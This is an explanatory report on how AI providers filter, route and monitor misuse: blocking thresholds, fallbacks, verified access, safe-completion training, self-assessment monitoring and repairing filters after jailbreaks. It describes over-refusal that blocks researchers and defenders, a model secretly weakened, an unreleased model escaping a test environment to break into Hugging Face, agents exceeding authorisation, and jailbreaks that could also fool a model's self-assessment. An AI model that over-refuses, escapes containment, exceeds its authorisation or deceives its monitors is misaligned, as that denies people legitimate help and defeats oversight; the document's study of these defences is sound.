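Individual reports suggest that the filters have affected some specialists. Silicon Canals reported that a researcher at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling found that the biology filter fired on essentially the first turn of new sessions. The filters check files, stored memory and search results as well as the user's message, which may explain why this happened so early. Material about an epidemic could trigger a fallback before the researcher asks about one.

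Limits that affect very little traffic overall can still be a serious obstacle for a few customers. Anthropic predicted that its hidden limits on AI development would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would affect roughly 30% of their requests or more. The real share was probably lower, because companies that develop AI tend to be heavy users.

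Providers could report false alarms by subject and by user to show where they are concentrated. The share of users who get a false alarm in at least a tenth of their sessions would reveal much more about a biologist's experience than the average across all traffic. Providers could estimate this share by reviewing a sample of flagged sessions from the users the filters stop most often.

### How wide the margin should be

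One argument for a wide margin is that users complain within hours if filters are too strict, whereas the provider may not find out that they are too loose until somebody has used the model to do serious harm. Matt Suiche, who works at the start-up Tolmo, complained that Fable treated a request for secure code as cybersecurity work and handed it to Opus. He still thought it better to start with the strictest limits and loosen them gradually, according to InternetUA's *Блокує безпечні промпти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

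A wide margin can also allow an earlier release. Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable by weeks or months. Everyone would have kept using older models during that time. A biologist whose question falls back to Opus gets the kind of answer available before the release, while a lawyer or an accountant benefits from the new model immediately.

Critics of wide margins can still argue that providers underestimate the cost of a false alarm. The people filters block most often include those who reduce the danger. If a security engineer can't use the best model to check a program, a flaw may remain for an attacker to find. Slower vaccine research can also lead to deaths. Suppose these losses raise the average cost of a false alarm from $1 to $1,000, while a miss costs $10,000. The threshold under the decision rule then rises from 0.01% to 9%.

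Supporters of a wide margin would reply that fallback prevents much of this loss, because the engineer still gets help from a capable model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of the tasks that the filters diverted to Opus. The two sets of tasks differed, so the gap doesn't precisely measure what users lose, but diverted users clearly got more help than a refusal would have given them. A provider can also give vetted professionals less restricted access. That works for established laboratories, though Anthropic planned to begin its biology programme with only a small number of researchers.

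People also disagree about what the margin keeps from attackers. Blocking a request on a stronger model adds little security if a weaker model can do the same thing. When Anthropic investigated the report that led to Fable's suspension in June, it found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws. Critics can reasonably ask why a filter should block such work at all. Anthropic answers that a filter can't exactly separate routine requests from those that would give attackers something new, so the company has to block some routine requests to be confident of stopping the others.

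This answer is convincing at launch, when the classifier is crude and the model's abilities are unfamiliar, but less so as the classifier improves. The August update suggests that much of the original biology margin compensated for a filter that could not yet recognise harmless questions. Users should not have to put up with the extra refusals for longer than it takes to fix the filter.

A provider could test whether a margin is still justified by having experts review a random sample of the requests it blocks. If the provider judges a miss to be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, blocking requests near the threshold is justified only if more than about one in 1,000 of them is harmful. If experts find no harmful requests among 3,000 sampled near the threshold, the true share is probably below 0.1%, which would make the threshold stricter than the provider's own estimate supports. The sample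 would have to include disguised requests that experts can recognise. Attackers might also send more of these once the margin narrowed, so the provider would need to repeat the review after every change.

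## What the user gets when a filter fires

The threshold determines when a filter fires, but the provider also has to choose what the user gets next. Suppose the filter flags the toxicologist's question about a lethal dose. The provider could answer it and keep a record, suspend the toxicologist's account, or do something in between.

| Response | What a mistaken flag costs the toxicologist | What a correct flag tells an attacker |
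|---|---|---|
| Answer and log the exchange | Some privacy, if a reviewer reads it | Nothing |
| Answer with a warning | A moment's irritation | That the filter noticed the request |
| Give a safe partial answer | The missing details | Roughly which details the provider protects |
| Pass the request to a weaker model | The difference between the two models' answers | That the filter fired, if the provider announces the switch |
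| Refuse | The whole answer | That this wording failed |
| Pause the account | All work on the service until the provider restores access | That the next attempt needs another account |

If the system only logs a request, attackers do not learn that the filter fired, but they get the complete answer. Logging suits requests that are dangerous only as part of a longer series, because a reviewer can recognise the series later. A warning does little against attackers, who learn that the filter fired and still get the answer. Warnings make more sense when the user is the person at risk, such as a parent who might mix two cleaning products by accident.

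A refusal can also reveal something about the material the user submitted. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* describes how defenders can treat a triggered guardrail as a sign of a possible security flaw. Attackers could presumably do the same.

### Partial answers and safe completions

Whether the user gets a partial answer depends mainly on how the developer trained the main model. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 fully answered the neutrally worded request but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

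Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the model's answer rather than the user's request. Under the revised policy on wrongdoing, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. Someone who asks how car thieves work can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions. If the user states an intention to hurt people, the model should refuse to give even general information.

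In the first of two training stages, the developers show a model each prompt with the relevant policy and record its reasoning and answer. They discard unsafe answers and train a new model to produce the remaining ones without seeing the policy. The new model learns to choose among a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

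The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and learns from the scores they receive. One grader scores the answer's helpfulness, h, and another its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s

Suppose a user asks how a poison works and how to make it. An answer with a complete recipe might score h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. An explanation of how the poison affects the body and how doctors treat it might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6. The helpfulness score also covers indirect help, such as a safer way to reach the user's goal, so the model can get a good reward even when it must withhold what the user asked for.

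Because the formula multiplies the two scores, extra helpfulness can make up for a minor breach of the policy. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.8 scores 0.72, more than the fully safe explanation. The harsher the safety grader is on minor breaches, the less this matters.

### How well safe completions worked

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The model with safe-completion training gave safer answers to dual-use prompts and was about as safe on the rest. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably less severe.

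They also found that GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, broadly agreed with the automated graders. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained model's in 30%.

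Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4, but this is less impressive than it looks because a bare refusal scores 1 and a reply with safety education scores 2. A model could gain a point simply by explaining its refusals. The prompts also came from ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how well the training resists an attacker who asks for the missing details one at a time.

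OpenAI still uses the same idea in its approach to questions about violence and in ChatGPT Images 2.0. Other researchers prefer to keep a clear refusal and improve what comes with it. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the boundary between allowed and refused requests but adds explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusal.

### Fallbacks and refusals

When a filter flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic chose this fallback because it considered an answer from Opus far better than a refusal. The filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. A fallback also gives attackers more help than a refusal does. In Anthropic's tests on hacking tasks, Fable made no progress when flagged requests were blocked, but performed about as well as Opus with the fallback on. A fallback makes sense only if the provider is willing to let attackers use the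 weaker model.

What users see depends on how they reach the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, the company's apps notify the user of each switch to the fallback. Developers who use the API without the fallback get a refusal with a category that explains it. Honest developers can use the category to work out what went wrong, but attackers can also use it to learn which filter to work on.

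### The hidden filter in Fable 5

Anthropic initially gave users no sign when Fable limited its help with developing advanced AI models. The restricted topics included systems for training large models across many computers and the design of specialised AI chips. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the system could modify the prompt, push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training to the model.

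Anthropic was concerned that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. It chose a hidden filter because users can probe a visible one. Suppose a rival laboratory asks for help with a large training system and sees a notice that Opus will answer instead. Its engineers can present the work as a university exercise and keep rewording the request until the notice disappears. A visible filter therefore has to cover the reworded requests too, many of which look like real exercises. If the laboratory gets a weaker answer without a notice, it doesn't know whether to try again, so a hidden filter can let more real exercises through.

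This argument assumes that the laboratory can't detect the filter by other means. Anthropic had disclosed the filter's existence in the system card, and AI developers can often run the code they receive and measure the result. The hidden filter would probably have misled people with the fewest resources most easily. A student with little computing power might blame a poor result on the original idea, while a large company could compare Fable's help with another model's.

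The secrecy also affected users whom the filter never touched. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, the expected 0.03% of traffic would be about 3,000 conversations, but any AI researcher who got a disappointing answer could suspect the filter was the cause.

Critics objected within hours of the release on 9 June 2026. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models and writes Interconnects, called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned" and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for biology. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify monopolies. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would still use its best model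 for AI research while limiting everyone else.

Anthropic apologised the next day and made the filter visible. It also warned that users might experience more false positives while it refined the new classifiers, as its argument about visible filters would predict. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy, but not Howard's objection to the restriction itself. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the visibility but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

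Anthropic was right to reverse the decision. A visible filter may interrupt more people, but they know to rephrase the request or use another model. Someone who receives a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks without knowing it was weakened.

### Losing access

Of the possible responses to a flag, pausing the account does the most damage when the flag is wrong, because it also stops work unrelated to the flagged request. The user may lose access to old conversations, and a company's product may stop working. A pause may only slightly delay an attacker who has other accounts. A single flag is therefore poor grounds for a pause, especially when most flags are false. Providers can first look for a pattern across the account's requests.

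Providers can also withdraw special permissions without closing the ordinary account. OpenAI mistakenly did this to some users it had approved for less restricted help with cybersecurity. In its troubleshooting guide, OpenAI blames a technical fault in its verification process and apologises. Those affected had to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

### Verified access for cybersecurity

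Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded in October 2026, loosens the cybersecurity filters for approved users. OpenAI's counterpart is Daybreak. Both programs have tiers that allow more dangerous work after stricter checks.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that flaws are real |
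| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised attempts to break into systems, writing exploits |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking security fixes |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Businesses and other large organisations | Advanced authorised security tests and controlled research on flaws |

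The two companies' access policies differed more at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (April 2026) contrasted OpenAI's plan for wider verified access with Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Anthropic's lowest tier is now open to individual researchers and volunteers who maintain free software.

Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may also ask for a live selfie. Organisations must supply their registration details and confirm that they follow certain security practices, because a stolen account with loosened filters would be valuable to a criminal. For Red Team Access, those practices include background checks and company-controlled devices. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must also have been in business for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and provide recent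 evidence of its work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

OpenAI also verifies individuals' identity and requires them to have a paid plan and sign in with a physical security key. Approval doesn't loosen the filters on every model. By late November 2026, Daybreak Blue reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra kept its standard safeguards unless the user had Daybreak Red. Users must turn on the looser setting, which keeps it from applying to unrelated work.

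Neither company removes every restriction. Anthropic still prohibits extortion and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and both companies warn that legitimate requests from approved users may sometimes be refused. Approval normally covers only an organisation's own security work, so a firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs separate permission from Anthropic.

### Verified access for the life sciences

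Approval for cybersecurity doesn't loosen Anthropic's biology filters. When it launched Fable 5, the company planned a separate biology programme that would let researchers use the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still on. Anthropic has also told applicants to its rare-disease grant programme that projects likely to trigger its biology classifiers might qualify for an exemption.

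OpenAI's biology programme relies heavily on institutions. It checks applicants' identity, their affiliation and whether the proposed research fits the institution's mission. These checks favour established laboratories, which can show that somebody supervises the work, over independent biologists, who may have equally good reasons to ask but nobody to vouch for them. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access to a specialised model, each with its own biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

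### Complaints about delay, identity and data

*Fuck your AI safeguards*, a November 2026 blog post by ./techtipsy, brings together the main complaints. The writer, a software engineer, asked Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he was working on. It found one that needed a single-line fix, then a safeguard stopped the work. He objected to waiting several days for an exemption, handing over a passport and losing any arrangement that kept his company's data from being stored. He then used GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, to confirm and fix the problem.

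Anthropic says people don't need special approval to review code and fix known issues, so at least part of this block may have been a mistake. But the engineer also wanted to test whether published attacks would work against his service, which is closer to the work that requires approval.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, although high demand has made the Red Team wait longer. Two days is reasonable for a security team that applies in advance, but far too long for someone who discovers the restriction during an attack. OpenAI's support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

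TechRadar reported in April 2026 that some Claude users feared Anthropic would store their identity documents and use them for other purposes. Anthropic says another company, Persona, holds the ID and selfie on its behalf. Anthropic's staff can view them when necessary, such as to review an appeal, but don't copy them. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. This arrangement limits what Anthropic holds, but users still have to trust a second company with their ID.

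The complaint about data retention is partly justified. Anthropic retains data from members of its cybersecurity programme by default so that it can investigate misuse, but organisations that already have a retention exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI handles retention separately, and Daybreak approval doesn't include an agreement to store no data. Retention is a particular problem for security teams because their prompts may describe flaws they haven't fixed yet.

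### Do filters slow defenders more than attackers?

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that filters hinder defenders more than attackers. He writes for Talos, the security research group of Cisco, which sells security products and has an interest in how far customers rely on AI companies' models. He says defenders lose time whenever a model refuses to analyse malware or explain an attack, while attackers can choose open-weight models that rarely refuse. Attackers can also remove the trained refusals from a copy of an open-weight model.

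Bianco's main example is an incident in July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face tried to investigate with its usual cloud model, but the model refused. Staff had to switch to the open-weight model GLM-5.2, which delayed their response. Bianco points out that Hugging Face had unusual expertise in running such models and that most companies would have found the switch harder.

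The example shows that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but also that defenders can use open-weight models. Whether filters put them at a disadvantage depends on how much better the filtered models are. If open-weight models are nearly as good, as Bianco believes, then attackers lose little by using them, and so do defenders who have prepared one in advance. If the filtered models are much better, unapproved defenders lose more, but the filters also keep something valuable from attackers. Bianco mentions that state-backed hackers moved to privately run models after AI companies banned them, which suggests that the bans at least forced them to change tools.

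Verified access could give defenders the advantage, since approved teams can use the strongest models with fewer restrictions and criminals should not be able to. That depends on the checks keeping criminals out and on defenders applying before they need help. A large bank's security team can apply early and pass the checks more easily than an engineer at a small company who handles security in spare moments. Bianco's advice to measure how often a model refuses and keep another one ready is sensible whichever side benefits more from filters.

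### Removing attack material from training

A developer can also try to make the model itself less useful to attackers, by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data.

Removing knowledge from an open-weight model also affects the copies that people run privately, which no filter can do. It requires no identity checks or stored prompts and produces no false alarms. But it can't distinguish between users, so a defender who needs to understand an attack loses access to the same knowledge as the person planning one. Anyone with the weights could also try to restore the knowledge with further training.

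Removal may also achieve less than the developer hopes, because a model that writes and understands ordinary software well can probably work out much of what the missing material would have taught it. Removing more might further reduce its hacking ability, but eventually the developer would have to remove material that programmers need to write secure code.

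## Watching for misuse after the conversation ends

Offline monitoring examines conversations after users have received their answers, when there is time to use a larger model and to compare conversations from different days and accounts. A live filter can miss a fraudster's polite email, but a review of the whole account that evening would find the orders in forty companies' names.

### What a single exchange hides

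A person can divide a harmful project into requests that each look ordinary. A fraudster might ask for a delivery notice on Monday, a sign-in page on Tuesday and, on Wednesday, a program that sends thousands of messages. Web developers ask for all of these, so only the combination suggests fraud. A filter that checks one conversation at a time misses it. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI similarly says that with more capable models, risks often emerge over a series of interactions.

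Spreading misuse over several accounts makes it even harder to detect, because each account's history then looks less suspicious. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that providers therefore have to store data long enough to compare it across time and accounts.

Offline review can also find misuse that nobody has written a rule about. Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, an Anthropic tool that extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic and the number of turns, and groups similar conversations. If one group turns out to involve a new kind of scam, which a classifier trained on the existing rules might have missed entirely, staff can investigate it and write a rule.

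### Why the live filter can be less strict

Later review can reduce the harm from a miss, which lets the live filter use a higher blocking threshold. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If later review stops harmful projects early enough to prevent 90% of the damage, a miss is only 100 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 1/101, or about 1%. The filter can then let through requests with a 0.1% to 1% chance of being harmful, of which at least 99 in 100 are harmless.

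The benefit of reviewing conversations after they end depends on how long the harmful project takes. If review has a 30% chance of detecting an operation on any given day, independently of other days, an operation that lasts ten days has a 0.7^10, or about 3%, chance of escaping detection. One that finishes within a day has a 70% chance.

If a single answer contains everything the user needs, later review prevents none of the damage, because the user keeps the answer even if the provider bans the account. The threshold for such requests has to stay at 0.1%, which is a strong reason for strict live filters on biological weapons. Some cyberattacks also move too fast for a nightly check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token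 to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours.

### How self-assessment works

Running a large model over every stored conversation would be expensive. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published in October, introduced a cheaper method in which Claude itself makes a preliminary assessment of each conversation. Anthropic had been using this method since June.

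After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude returns a compact assessment with these fields:

- whether the user may have asked for something harmful
- the type of harm
- a priority score, which tells staff how soon to look at the conversation
- whether Claude declined to help
- a one-sentence reason for the verdict

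If the fraudster had admitted the email's purpose and still received it, the assessment might classify the request as harmful, label it fraud, assign it a medium priority, record that the model didn't refuse, and describe the plan to steal passwords in one sentence. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, users don't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

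Like a probe, self-assessment needs little extra computing because it reuses work the main model has already done. The intermediate results for every token are still in the KV cache, whereas a separate classifier must process the whole transcript, often along with a long set of rules. If the conversation takes up 20,000 tokens and the rules another 5,000, the classifier processes 25,000 tokens, while self-assessment adds perhaps 100 for the instruction and the reply. Even if the main model needs ten times as much computing per token, self-assessment takes about 4% of the classifier's work. 凤凰网 reports a measured increase of less than 2% in the computing needed to run the model.

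The instruction can stay short because Claude learns the rules in training. A stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, reads the full rules and writes example assessments, and Claude learns to produce similar ones. This training corrects Claude only on the assessment, not on the user's messages or the answer, so it doesn't teach Claude to imitate the harmful material. Reinforcement learning then rewards assessments that use the right format, spot violations, name the correct category and subcategory, record refusals accurately and assign a priority close to the stronger model's.

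### How much it catches

At a false positive rate of 1%, self-assessment on Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

Zhang and colleagues thus measured agreement with another model rather than accuracy. If both models overlook the same kind of harm, the evaluation doesn't count it as a miss. Claude may also have inherited blind spots from the stronger model it learned from in training.

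The method works much better with larger models. 凤凰网 reports that, of four models, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, again at a 1% false positive rate. That 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two results probably come from different tests. A provider with a small main model would gain little from self-assessment and might do better with a separate classifier.

Anthropic also tested whether Claude could detect kinds of harm that were missing from its assessment training. When researchers removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud, Claude's detection of the missing category hardly fell, and for fraud it remained above 80%. This is encouraging for detecting new kinds of misuse, but Claude's other training data surely covered fraud and hacking. A kind of misuse that nobody has yet described would be a harder test.

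### From 100,000 false alarms to a review queue

On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a 1% false positive rate means about 100,000 false alarms a day. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example, self-assessment flags 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones, so fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. Reading every flagged conversation at two minutes each would take about 3,360 hours, or a full working day for 420 people.

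The priority score determines which conversations people read first. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 harmful conversations are serious, and that self-assessment flags 94 of these and gives them all a high score. If one false alarm in 200 also gets a high score, reviewers have 594 conversations to read, which takes about 20 hours. Roughly 16% of these conversations are serious. The other flags are still somewhat useful, because several from the same account may form a pattern.

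Counting flags by account sharply reduces false alarms. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, and the system alerts a reviewer only when an account gets at least three flags in a day. If false alarms are independent, an honest account has about a 0.1% chance of reaching three, so reviewers see about 500 honest accounts instead of 100,000 harmless conversations. An account with five harmful conversations has about a 93% chance of reaching three, even though self-assessment misses 22% of harmful conversations.

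In practice, false alarms cluster on the same users. A toxicologist whose questions trigger one flag will probably trigger more, and could end up in the review queue every day. A human reviewer can recognise the toxicologist's work and clear the account, which is a good reason not to ban users based on the number of flags alone.

Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night, according to 凤凰网, and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to its safety team. The system found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from one business customer, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group using Claude Code to automate scams that win victims' trust and then take their savings. Self-assessment also recorded cases in which Claude, working as an agent, did things its user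 hadn't authorised. Zhang and colleagues confirm that the method revealed large-scale misuse other methods had missed.

Reviewing stored conversations can also establish what happened while a live filter was off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine every message that people sent during the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The check depended on having stored transcripts, and it could miss harm that Sonnet 5 didn't recognise.

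### A misled model as its own judge

A jailbreak that gets Claude to write something harmful might also lead Claude to judge the conversation harmless. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, calls this a circular dependency. He argues that small moderation models understand less but aren't necessarily misled by a prompt that has misled the main model.

Self-assessment may still work after some jailbreaks, because Claude is answering a different question. A story that persuades Claude to write a recipe need not persuade it that the recipe is safe. Claude can also read the finished answer, which it could not do when it decided to help. But the misleading prompt is still in the conversation, and someone who knows about the method could try to influence the assessment as well as the answer.

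Anthropic tested self-assessment as a live filter and found that it reduced the success rate of attacks from 79% to 54%, stopping only about a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. 凤凰网 attributes this weak result to feedback, since a blocked attacker learns which wording failed and can try another. The test shows that attackers can get past self-assessment when they see its verdicts, but it didn't measure how often a jailbreak that fools the main model also fools the assessment on the first attempt, which is the rate that matters for offline use.

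Anthropic therefore runs self-assessment in the background, so attackers don't immediately learn that they have been flagged. This makes workarounds harder to find, though attackers can infer from an eventual ban that something was detected. The 78% and 94% figures don't settle O'Shei's objection either, because they are averages over many conversations and most harmful requests may not involve a jailbreak.

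Zhang and colleagues argue that assessments improve as the model does, because the same model holds the conversation and judges it. The results for different model sizes support this for ordinary misuse. Self-assessment does not protect against deliberate deception, however, because a future model that could hide its intentions in an answer could also lie in the assessment, a limitation that 凤凰网 also mentions. This is a good reason to keep separate classifiers, as Anthropic does, and Anthropic describes self-assessment as an additional layer.

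### Operations that lasted for weeks

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations, from schools and shops to government agencies. The group worked on several projects in parallel. In some, members looked for flaws in security products or gathered public documents, as honest researchers also do, while in others they broke into companies. The projects shared tools, and the group saved its lists of targets and stolen passwords between sessions so that Claude could continue where it had stopped. A filter that read one exchange might have classified some of this work as legitimate research, but the shared tools and saved records connected it to the break-ins. Anthropic banned the accounts.

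In another case, a French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month. The activist accessed Claude only through stolen API keys, the passwords that let a company's software use it, and switched between keys so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. The material taken from one campaign platform included about 140,000 records containing people's political opinions.

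Counting flags works less well when someone steals a company's key. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a company with 100,000 conversations a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, and that number would typically vary by about 31 in either direction by chance. If the thief added 50 flagged conversations, the total would look like a slightly busy day. An unusual subject is easier to notice. If someone suddenly used a hospital's key to scan the websites of political parties, that should stand out even if the number of flags barely changed.

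According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds suspicious activity through partner organisations and public sources as well as its own records. It attributes its bans of 832 accounts for cyber-related violations between March 2025 and March 2026 to a combination of automated safeguards and investigators. Anthropic concluded that how well attackers coordinate their work is now a better sign of how dangerous they are than their technical skill. Coordination rarely shows in a single conversation, so this finding favours reviewing many conversations together. Anthropic also used the findings to update its classifiers and probes.

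None of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Anthropic credits the stronger safeguards on those models. That is plausible, but the report includes only operations that were discovered, so it can't rule out others.

### Customers who do not want their data kept

A provider can compare conversations over weeks only if it stores them, and many businesses have contracts that forbid this. Under zero data retention, the provider analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers. A reviewer could therefore see that an account had triggered forty flags but could not read the conversations to find out why.

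When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping these customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. Consumer plans didn't change because Anthropic already retained their conversations. Banks, law firms and hospitals objected that their rules tightly restrict access to client files or medical records. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers and in September announced a new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Until it was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 without retention, which reduced its ability to find misuse spread over time in their conversations.

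*Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened the public beta of its misuse monitoring on 23 November. The customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and encrypts them with its own keys. Anthropic's automated system analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen passwords and agents that exceed their instructions. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case, an alert that contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then reads the flagged conversations and reports back to Anthropic. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds that no employee of Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations, and that Anthropic doesn't use them to train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud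 company runs the monitoring itself.

Keeping the logs in the customer's cloud solves much of the confidentiality problem. But the customer now has to staff the queue of alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. A large bank already has people who investigate suspicious employees, while a smaller firm may leave an alert unread over a weekend, and Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations in its place. The customer has a strong reason to act when a thief is using its key, but less reason when the alert concerns its own profitable project.

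The arrangement also makes it harder to recognize that several companies are victims of the same attacker. If an attacker rotates among keys stolen from five companies, each company's team can read only the conversations that used its own keys, and Anthropic depends on their reports to connect them. OpenAI was testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. It sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without the underlying conversation, so OpenAI could notice similar signals from several customers. More detailed signals would let OpenAI infer more but would also reveal more about the customer.

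## Repairing a filter when a workaround is found

When a reviewer, customer or outside researcher finds a workaround for the live filter, the provider has to update the filter to catch it without blocking many more harmless requests. Piet and colleagues found that retraining a filter weekly on its own labels can keep up with gradual changes to familiar workarounds. But if the filter labels a new attack as harmless, someone has to correct that label.

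### From the first report to the release

When a researcher reports a workaround, such as a type of role-play that gets a chatbot to write a recipe for a poison, the first delay is the time before anyone competent reads the report. In June 2026, Anthropic announced a team to watch its main channels for such reports around the clock. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* that Sangfor Technologies, a Chinese company that sells a filter for other companies' chatbots, collects workarounds from its customers, its own red-teaming, research papers and security forums.

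An engineer then tries to reproduce the failure, which can take many attempts because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. If the role-play works one time in 20, there is a 36% chance that 20 attempts will all fail. The engineer also checks whether the role-play works for other harmful requests. A chemist may have to judge whether the recipe would work, because a confident but useless answer is much less urgent. The provider uses these findings to decide how quickly to act and how many extra false alarms to accept in the meantime.

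The provider can take temporary measures long before a retrained filter is ready. It can block the reported wording, suspend accounts that use it, lower the threshold for questions about poisons, or send those questions to a weaker model. These measures are crude. A lower threshold, for example, would stop the role-plays but also more of the toxicologist's questions, so the provider should restore the old threshold once the retrained filter is in place.

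Sangfor used to repair its filter entirely by hand. The blue team (the staff who defend the product) identified the attack, analysts assessed it, annotators labelled new examples, and engineers retrained and released the filter. Each threat took 40 to 90 hours, and the team could handle only three or four a month. Since April 2026, a system called SESG has done most of the repair work.

| Step | Who does it | Approximate time |
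|---|---|---|
| Confirm the failure, describe it and supply at least 30 examples | Blue team | 2 hours |
| Write about 4,000 training examples | Language models | 5 hours |
| Check the examples and choose which to keep | Automated system, using the current filter | 3 hours |
| Retrain the filter | Automated system, on eight graphics processors | 6 hours |
| Correct remaining errors, if necessary | Automated system | 8 hours |

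To repair the role-play failure, language models use the blue team's examples to work out how to rewrite plain requests in the same style. They then rewrite equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so that the filter doesn't learn to block role-play itself. The filter Sangfor released in March tended to do that. In a test, it caught 97.4% of harmful role-plays but also blocked 66.9% of harmless ones. After the repair, it caught 97.7% of the harmful role-plays and blocked 1.7% of the harmless ones.

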